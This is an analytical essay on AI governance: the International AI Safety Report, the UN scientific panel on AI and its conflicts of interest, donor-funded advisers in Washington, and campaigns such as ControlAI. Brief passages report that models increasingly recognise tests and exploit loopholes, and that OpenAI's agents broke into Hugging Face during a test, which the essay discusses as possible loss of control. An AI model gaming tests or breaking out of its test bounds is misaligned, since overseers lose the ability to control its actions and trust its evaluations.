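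Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report, said at the New Delhi summit that the report aims to offer a "ground truth" without prescribing policy, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers*. The report's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose useless rules if they act before the evidence is clear, but may be too late if they wait. This is a fair description of the problem, though it makes waiting sound dangerous, which will appeal to people who already want to act.

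### AGI and loss of control in the two editions

Both editions are about "general-purpose AI", meaning existing systems that can do many kinds of task. The 2025 edition defines AGI as a potential future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks, which is close to the working definition used so far. Neither edition forecasts when AGI will arrive. The 2025 edition says that further progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. The 2026 edition says that, up to 2030, progress could plausibly stall, continue, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research.

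The International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The 2025 edition reported a broad consensus that existing systems could not cause this, but opinion about the next several years ranged from "implausible" to "likely". The 2026 edition said that existing systems still lacked the necessary abilities, but that relevant ones, such as working autonomously, had improved. It also said that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to find loopholes in the tests. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

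So the writers became more worried while the declarations expressed less concern. But when the writers report that experts consider something anywhere from implausible to likely, a minister can't tell whether the experts are evenly split or only one person holds an extreme view. Publishing the numbers from a survey of the contributors would have been more informative.

Some evidence suggests that the Safety Report has influenced policy. In June 2025 an expert group convened by California's governor cited it and used the same three categories of AI risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. California's legislators then drew on the group's work for a law on frontier models, passed that September. By the grades used earlier, the borrowed categories count as adoption, but they don't establish that the law would have been different without the Safety Report. Rishi Bommasani, a lead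 writer of the Californian document, had also helped write the Safety Report, and he could have brought the same ideas to California's policymakers even if it had never existed.

### The UN picks forty experts

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as its risks, but not military uses. The General Assembly created the panel by resolution in August 2025, along with an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel must give the meeting a yearly report that summarises existing research and does not prescribe policy. It can also issue short briefs at any time.

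More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places on the UN's panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. António Guterres, the secretary-general, then proposed a list to the General Assembly. According to the UN, the criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and sexes, with "due consideration" for governments' nominations. The UN does not explain how it weighed these criteria.

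The General Assembly approved the list of panel members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Inquirer reported that an American diplomat called the selection "nontransparent" and complained that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies. The complaint about transparency is reasonable, but the one about authoritarian influence is weaker, because no country has more than two members, and China and the United States have two each. Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The only member listed under Russia, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, which the Russian state controls.

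The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. At least four others had worked on the Safety Report: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, had been the UN's nominee for the report. The UN naturally wants people with experience, but because of this overlap, agreement between the two bodies is not the same as two independent opinions.

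### What the UN panel has published

In July 2026 the panel issued the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), ahead of a fuller report due in 2027. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) led with the findings that two countries hold about 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, and that the chance to write common rules may soon pass. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but it can still push governments to act sooner.

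In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and treated the everyday harms of existing systems more thinly, without explaining why. They noted that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They also found it inconsistent that the panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, but relied on developers' benchmark scores and on estimates of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing, the kind of measure that METR introduced. METR isn't a developer, though it depends on developers for access.

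In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. He sees this as the latest step in a trend. In 2023, for example, the OECD dropped the phrase "human-defined objectives" from its 2019 definition. Salvaggio fears that laws based on such definitions will let companies escape blame. The danger seems smaller than he suggests, since a law can define a car without mentioning its manufacturer and still hold the manufacturer liable for faulty brakes. He also acknowledges that the panel identified design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

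The UN panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, covered the Hugging Face attack of ten weeks earlier. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The Safety Report's definition is much stricter, because it also requires that there be no clear way to regain control. OpenAI did stop its agents, so the attack doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition, but it arguably met the UN panel's for a few days. Whether loss of control has "already happened" may therefore depend on which definition is used.

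In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said that it did not predict severe loss of control, but that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The same day, several of its members warned journalists against apocalyptic language (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*). Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

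The coverage did not always preserve that distinction. The panel had suggested that AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security. *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, in Hindustan Times, turned this into a statement that people "must" no longer treat AI safety merely as a question of corporate governance.

### The dispute over conflicts of interest

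Panel members serve in a personal capacity and have to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) had recommended a stricter approach, choosing experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The EU's scientific panel on AI excludes anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one.

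The UN's forty-member AI panel includes four experts whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, as Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's public *Panel Members* page lists their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Salesforce have both invested in Anthropic, so three of the four draw salaries from companies with a financial interest in the developers that the panel assesses.

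On 25 September 2026, four days after the panel's brief on OpenAI's agents, the British news site Byline Times published Nafeez Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. Ahmed (2026) described the panel as "supposedly independent" and said that it had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed.

Outsiders can't check such ties against what members declared. Tucker and his colleagues couldn't have done so even in July, because the preliminary report contained no declarations by individual members, and the UN's page about the members gives only short biographies. Readers therefore can't tell whether a member declared a tie or concealed it.

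Public information confirms at least one connection of the kind Byline Times alleged. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop safer AI. Its early donors included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. The UN's biography of him mentions LawZero but not its donors.

How much this matters depends on what the donors stand to gain. An investor in Anthropic might welcome a harsh report about OpenAI, but the panel criticised the methods currently used to train AI agents in general, including Anthropic's. LawZero has a more direct interest, because it is working on an alternative to those methods. Bengio said the attack raised "serious questions" about them, and he probably founded LawZero because he already had such doubts. It would still be better for someone else to write that part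 of the panel's conclusions, or at least for the report to state LawZero's interest beside the claim.

By acknowledging conflicts, the UN did not concede that the panel's findings were wrong. A disclosure rule is supposed to bring conflicts to light, and a panel of forty leading AI experts with no interests to disclose would be hard to assemble. What matters is whether anyone then has to step aside. Tucker and colleagues had already asked for a standing committee with rules on this, as well as for the size and conditions of donations to the panel itself. Its named funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which comes from a technology fortune. (Dignum has an interest too, which she discloses: she sat on the UN body that proposed the panel.)

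### Lessons from the climate panel

| | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' power over the text | They approve the summary line by line | Their nominees advise the chair | None, according to the UN |
| Interests | Authors disclose them confidentially to a standing committee | Readers see names and affiliations | Members must disclose them; readers see affiliations |
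| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year |

Like the UN panel, the IPCC doesn't publish its authors' individual disclosures, but the IPCC has a committee to review them, under rules set by its member governments. The UN resolution left the AI panel to write its own rules. According to Oweke, governments accepted this because they couldn't agree on anything more detailed. The European Medicines Agency goes further than either panel by publishing individual declarations in a searchable database.

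Governments also argued about how much control they should have over the panel. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that his side wanted a modest role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Line-by-line approval by governments is slow and can weaken a report, but it makes it awkward for a government to later deny what it approved. The US government has not approved any of the UN panel's text, so it is free to ignore it.

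The panel's independence from the UN is also less clear than the table suggests. Oweke says that governments did not want the digital office to run the secretariat, but the office's head coordinates it. The UN insists that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Common Dreams reported that the UN and the ITU also convene a separate AI for Good Global Commission, which the head of Salesforce co-chairs and which includes Amazon's chief executive. A newspaper that attributes a view to "a UN AI body" could mean the panel or the commission.

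Speed is the best argument for the newer panels. An IPCC-style assessment of the Hugging Face attack might have appeared in 2032, after the models involved had gone out of use. But the UN panel gives its thematic briefs less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and it released the one on this attack as an "advance unedited version". Reviewing the evidence properly takes months, so I think governments should accept less scrutiny on urgent subjects, provided the panel publishes its members' declarations, which should already exist, at the same time.

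## Grants and fellowships that place AI advisers in Washington

An expert panel's report is one of hundreds of documents that reach a senator's office. An adviser there can decide whether anyone reads it, and may write the first draft of the senator's bill. Private donors pay for some of these advisers by funding organisations that train or employ them. The advisers then join or brief the government offices that make decisions.

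Coefficient Giving, which made the grants described here under its old name, Open Philanthropy, has attracted more attention than any other donor. It has funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs a fellowship; Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank; and the RAND Corporation, a much older research organisation that does a lot of work for the US government.

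### How a Horizon fellow reaches Congress

Horizon's fellows begin with about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in policymaking, as the organisation explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. They then talk to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and Horizon funds the placement when a fellow and a host choose each other. Placements can last up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the executive branch, so an office can gain an adviser without spending its own salary budget.

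Horizon's 2025 class had 27 fellows, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Cohort Size* (2026). Longterm Wiki also lists 150 "fellows placed", but that figure comes from a Horizon review and includes everyone whom any of Horizon's programmes had helped into technology policy. TechCongress, which runs a similar fellowship, announced 15 technologists for congressional offices in 2026 in *Where They're Serving*.

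Horizon was little known until October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

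Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for congressional foreign policy experts through an arm's-length foundation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy.

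Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. But Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy promised ideological diversity and said candidates need not hold any particular worldview. The two accounts are compatible, because someone can be interested in a risk and think it remote. However, a programme that advertises an interest in catastrophic risks will attract people who worry about them, even if it does not screen applicants for that belief.

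Horizon names its fellows on its website, so their placements are well documented, but there is much less evidence of what they did there. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow worked under senior aides, and Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Photographs showed two fellows inside a closed Senate forum on AI, which is evidence that they had contact with decision-makers but not that they influenced a bill.

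Zwetsloot's main defence was that Congress lacked technical staff. He told Politico that government offices needed permanent experts, partly "to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying", and hoped that fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. Critics of the network also acknowledged the shortage. The head of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for strict AI laws, guessed that the average congressional staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

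This is a good reason for an office to accept a fellow, but a weaker reason for a donor with strong views on AI to fund one. Free experts may also make Congress slower to hire its own. An office could reduce the problem at no cost by naming the fellow's original funder on any memo or draft bill the fellow helps write.

It is sometimes hard to find out who funds the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In 2023 its executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not tell Politico how much of its money came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings compiled by Granted AI show $11.8 million that year from Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust, with the stated purpose "health", and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised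 funds, which are accounts from which a donor recommends gifts, and the filings name only the manager.

### CSET and the road to the White House

Open Philanthropy paid to create CSET. In January 2019, it recommended $55 million over five years. Good Ventures records another $8 million in January 2021, and Open Philanthropy added $38.92 million that August. The three grants total $101.92 million.

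When Open Philanthropy explained the first grant, it argued that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. But it also worried that CSET might do harm by drawing "premature regulatory attention" to AI. That worry makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy's aim was to buy regulation, although its view may have changed by 2023, when some of the people it funded were calling for licences.

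The funder put unusual weight on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence agencies' research arm. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny left for the Biden White House in March 2021, and the funder made the $38.92 million grant five months later. CSET had also promised to train people for policy jobs, and by 2021 it reported having former staff at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

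The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records obtained through freedom of information requests to show that Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan, a CSET researcher, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan while he was in office, and the donor had funded the think tank that supplied him.

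Buchanan helped to design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested in early 2021, later urged the Trump administration to keep the limits. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper acknowledged that such ties do not show that donors dictate anyone's opinions. The accusation also fits badly with Open Philanthropy's stated view that Washington already pursued technological superiority too much, because limits designed to keep China behind are a clear case of that pursuit.

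CSET discloses more than many think tanks do. Its *Funding Policy* requires staff to declare outside interests that overlap with their work, and lets managers require a note in a report or take someone off a project. However, the register of interests is internal, and the public list of donors gives only ranges. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top range, "$10,000,000+", and the list doesn't show that it has given about ten times that minimum.

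### One per cent of RAND

Matheny became RAND's president in 2022. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk, to be spent at Matheny's discretion, and he chose to fund a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes a second gift of $10.5 million that October, also to be spent at his discretion. Politico reported a further $10 million for biosecurity.

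RAND reportedly received about $1.4 billion from the US government between 2019 and 2023. The two AI gifts come to

16 / 1,400 = 1.1%

of that sum. But this sets one year's gifts against five years of government money. If the government paid RAND about the same amount each year, it paid $280 million in 2023, and the AI gifts equalled 5.7% of that. Both percentages are small, and RAND as a whole plainly did not depend on Open Philanthropy.

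A single programme at RAND might depend on these gifts even if RAND as a whole does not. RAND's government money is spread over defence, health, education and much else, while Matheny could direct the gifts to a few projects. He later allocated an entire $6 million gift to one centre, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. If that centre spent $12 million a year, for example, the gift would cover half of its budget but equal only about 2% of what the government pays RAND. Anyone judging whether a RAND report on AI is independent therefore needs to know the budget of the team that wrote it, because RAND's total budget is of little help.

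RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that strict guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". Other donors have paid for such work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND on testing AI for dangerous abilities. About $17 million of that was for METR.

### Who wrote the Biden order

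President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. That December, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key role in it. In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about RAND's role (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz opposed the order and said it promoted "woke" safety standards, so his letter is more useful for its evidence than for its conclusions.

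RAND's people clearly had access. Matheny had worked in the Biden White House until June 2022, as had Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist at the centre of Bordelon's report.

There is also good evidence that RAND helped the White House draft the order. According to the letter, RAND's president, Matheny, said so shortly before the signing. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported a larger role, in which Alstott and colleagues supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which covered safety standards and required companies to report on their most powerful models.

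It is much harder to establish whether the order would have been different without RAND. Cruz points out that the order contains all six recommendations Alstott made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. The testimony came before the order, so it could have influenced the order's contents. But if RAND was already working on the order by then, Alstott may have been recommending measures he knew the White House had adopted. Cruz also gives no reason in his letter to think the six ideas were unusual.

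Another document suggests that officials did not accept everything RAND's staff proposed. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, saying that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, "off the public internet". Hiday told Politico that this was because the document wasn't final. Sam Altman of OpenAI was also urging Congress to adopt licences. Yet the order required companies to report to the government but not to obtain a licence. Either RAND's staff had dropped the idea by the autumn, or somebody in the White House turned it down.

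Dated drafts of section 4 from before and after RAND's contribution would settle most of the question of RAND's influence on the order. If the order's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations first appeared in a text from RAND, that influence would be hard to deny.

The timing of the grants is easier to check. The April gift could have supported people who worked on the order. The October gift arrived in the month of the signing, too late to have paid for much of the drafting. The $6 million for the technology centre came at least nine months after the signing.

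Trump rescinded the order less than 15 months after it was issued. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Desouza, 2026) reports that his administration has focused on getting federal agencies to adopt AI faster. But in May 2026, after Claude Mythos alarmed his officials, Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) described a coming "head-spinning policy pirouette" back towards Biden's approach. This suggests that some of the order's contents might have appeared eventually whoever had drafted it, though reviving a policy is also easier when somebody has already written it down.

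### What the donor stood to gain

Politico described ties between Open Philanthropy and the AI companies, including the 2017 grant to OpenAI. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended both 2023 AI gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. Matheny had joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. By 2024 he was also on Horizon's board, while RAND was hosting Horizon's fellows.

Open Philanthropy answered that its grant to OpenAI had bought no shares and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz did own Anthropic shares but pledged to put any profit back into philanthropy. If these statements are true, nobody involved stood to get richer from a new rule, but people can also favour a company because they believe in it or have friends there. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's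 president.

The two sides also disagreed about who would benefit from regulation. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, which would protect them from competitors. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups. The spokesperson's argument holds for a reporting rule that applies only above a very high computing threshold, because small companies are exempt until they reach it. Raji's holds for a licence that every developer needs before starting, since that favours companies that already have lawyers. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023, which counts against the theory that the network was pushing for licences on Anthropic's behalf.

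The spokesperson also claimed that Open Philanthropy funds people who don't share its fears. At least one grant supports this claim. Open Philanthropy recommended $863,143 to Princeton for a project led by Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology". The grant was less than 1% of what CSET received, and it paid for a test of how well AI can do AI research, a subject of particular interest to people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly.

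### Company money and free-market think tanks

AI companies also have ways to reach the same offices. CSET, often described as an Open Philanthropy creation, lists Google's charitable arm among donors of $1 million to $10 million, and Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and Scale AI as donors of smaller sums. These amounts are modest compared with the main grant. Still, it is as important to ask whether Nvidia's money influences a think tank's report on chip exports as whether Moskovitz's money influences one on extinction.

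Private funders have paid for government staff before. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) summarises a Politico investigation into Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Politico reported that the initiative had indirectly paid the salary of an official at the White House science office who became the office's chief of staff. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook".

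Think tanks that favour light regulation also supply advisers. Dean Ball worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University that Charles Koch's foundations have long funded. In 2025 he left for the Trump White House, where he helped draft its AI Action Plan. His path closely resembles Buchanan's, and it is equally weak evidence that a donor chose the policy, because in both cases the president probably picked an adviser who already agreed with him.

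The heads of large companies can lobby the president directly, without think tanks. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) names Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as key figures in lobbying him not to sign an order in May 2026. If the account is right, it is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the RAND case, because Trump was close to signing the order and then did not.

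### Too much influence, or too little

The critics in Politico's reporting saw the network as a powerful lobby, but some people inside the field complained that it hardly lobbied at all. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) campaigned openly for a law requiring licences and independent audits for advanced AI. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices in two years, and three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. It ran out of money and closed in 2025.

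Former CAIP staff partly blamed funders for its closure. By their estimate, under 3% of the money for AI safety went to advocacy, and AI governance researchers outnumbered advocates by at least three to one. Funders worried that a clumsy campaign could make AI safety a partisan cause, whereas a poor research paper would only waste money. American tax law also discourages funding advocacy, because gifts to groups that mainly lobby are not tax-deductible and many foundations cannot make them. The former staff also admitted that CAIP had hired too quickly and lacked technical expertise, and that they didn't really know what effect it had had. One closure can't show that funders are biased against advocacy, since the same funders might have supported a better-run group.

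The two complaints can be reconciled. Donors paid for many fellows, think-tank reports and expert witnesses, all of which influence officials without a public campaign. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe the field as an elite-led project, unlike the movements on climate change and animal welfare, which early on presented their causes as problems for society at large. A senator's aide might therefore have heard a great deal about AI catastrophe in 2023 even though few voters wrote to the senator about it.

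Advisers and lobbyists may receive more money, as may election campaigns and journalism. Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make it easier for employees who own shares to use them for donations. Many joined the company because they worry about AI, so some of the money will probably go to organisations that advise governments on it. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. Horizon takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, but it does accept gifts from individuals, who could include Anthropic engineers. If an engineer gave through a donor-advised fund, Horizon's tax filing would not name her, and the senator whose office received the fellow might never learn where the money came from.

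## Signed statements, campaign groups and draft laws

Advisers persuade senators in private, but people who organise a signed statement want as many people as possible to see it, because the signatures show that respected people agree.

Suppose a hundred researchers each fear that AI could be catastrophic, but each will say so only after ten colleagues have. All of them stay silent. If an organiser collects their signatures privately and publishes them on a single day, the researchers and reporters can see how many share the fear, even though nobody's opinion has changed. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, said one purpose of its 2023 statement on extinction was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took severe risks seriously.

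However, a list of signatures doesn't show how many people were asked to sign, or who read the text and refused. Three hundred names look the same whether the organiser approached 350 people or 10,000. AI Impacts, by contrast, reports its survey's response rate, so readers can argue about the 85% of researchers who did not reply.

### From a pause to a ban

| Statement | Organiser | Request | Some signatories |
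|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; governments should impose a moratorium if they won't | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | The world should make the risk of extinction from AI a priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei |
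| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice |

Musk gave the Future of Life Institute money for safety research years before he signed its pause letter. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it a far larger gift of cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the Center for AI Safety.

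The pause letter's request was the easiest to check, and it failed. *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, an announcement by Rep. Sherman's office of his own AI bill, states that "The pause didn't happen, nor is any future pause likely". Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, which required nothing specific of anybody. They had not signed the pause letter, which would have required them to stop work. In 2025, when the request was for a ban, the company heads again did not sign. The organisers instead sought support from across the political spectrum, and the signatories included Bannon, who had advised Trump, and Rice, who had advised Obama.

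Another statement, Pacing the Frontier, followed in July 2026, and by September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for "pacing" too. The word is unusual in this setting, so the overlap probably isn't chance, though people inside the companies may have used it first. "Pacing" commits a company to less than "pause" does, because a company can claim to be pacing itself at almost any speed. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, objected in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that simply slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. ControlAI is a London campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide.

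### One sentence, several meanings

The extinction statement is a single 22-word sentence that calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It gives no probability, date, cause or remedy. People could therefore sign it whether they put the risk at one in a thousand this century or expect to die of it within ten years, and whether they want a treaty or only more research grants.

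Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement. After seeing the headlines, he explained in a blog post that week, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought the risk was like those of pandemics and nuclear war, which deserve serious attention but not panic, and he had read the statement that way. His reading is a stretch because the statement does mention extinction, which the newspapers emphasized, but he had evidently given more weight to its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

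Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, found something similar among those who signed the pause letter. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they asked the first hundred signatories about their motives. Relatively few of those who replied saw AI as a looming threat to humanity. Many were more worried about how fast companies were racing each other, and many doubted that a six-month pause would happen or achieve much but signed to start a debate. Those who replied may not be typical of the tens of thousands who signed later, and the students let interviewees approve how the paper represented them, so anyone who regretted an alarming remark could soften it. Still, the study shows that signing the letter didn't necessarily mean expecting a pause.

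Signatures are therefore good evidence only that the signatories accept the weakest reading of a statement. For the extinction statement, that reading is roughly that governments should take dangers from AI about as seriously as pandemics. This is still worth knowing, because in 2022 many officials would have been surprised to hear it from the heads of the leading laboratories.

### The objection from AI ethics

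The pause letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days, the four published a reply. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data without permission, flooding the internet with synthetic text and concentrating power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of powerful digital minds made the companies' products sound more capable than they were and drew attention away from the people responsible for them.

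Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, responded similarly when critics made the same objection to the extinction statement. He argued that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to address only present harms or to ignore them.

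Hendrycks is right that a society can deal with several risks at once, but a summit lasts two days and a minister gives one speech, so some risks have to come first. The unions and campaigners who complained about Bletchley Park had a better case than a critic who says that extinction talk displaces other concerns everywhere, because they could point to a particular agenda. They would still have needed to show that the time would otherwise have gone to face recognition or working conditions, rather than to economic growth, as happened in Paris. Experiments have found little sign that extinction talk displaces other concerns in public opinion, but they can't show whether it changes how ministers divide their time.

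### From signatures to briefings

ControlAI meets legislators before asking for their signatures. Miotti's reason was that most of the lawmakers he met had never heard of superintelligence, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. A published statement would be unlikely to persuade them.

About three ControlAI advisers in Britain gathered 125 parliamentary supporters in sixteen months, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum that favours giving the group more money. That is between two and three supporters per adviser each month. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which brought in only an estimated five to ten supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

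The 125 signatories are fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses, and the statement they signed is milder than what ControlAI wants. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but it ends by asking the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", not by asking for a ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed when supporters of a ban wrote to Andy Burnham in September 2026. Quoting the 125 as support for a ban repeats the mistake headline writers made with Schneier.

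Other people worried about AI have preferred to make the subject respectable among scientists first and let ministers hear about it from them. That order seems to fit Belfield's conditions for persuasion and the preferences of the funders who were wary of open campaigning. ControlAI's record suggests that legislators will listen to a campaigner sooner than those funders expected, but it doesn't show that respectability was unnecessary. In a January 2026 speech, Lord Fairfax quoted the extinction statement, asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and thanked ControlAI for its help with the speech, according to a debate transcript from Parallel Parliament (2026). An adviser would have had much less to show him without Hinton's and Bengio's signatures on that statement.

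ControlAI also has advocates outside AI research, including Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who advises the group. In June 2026, he argued in a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban.

The group publishes no list of its donors. Its American arm is a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely and does not have to disclose its donors. The Guardian and Wired both named Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, as a supporter, but neither gave an amount. His money later came up in accusations of coordination.

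### The British bill

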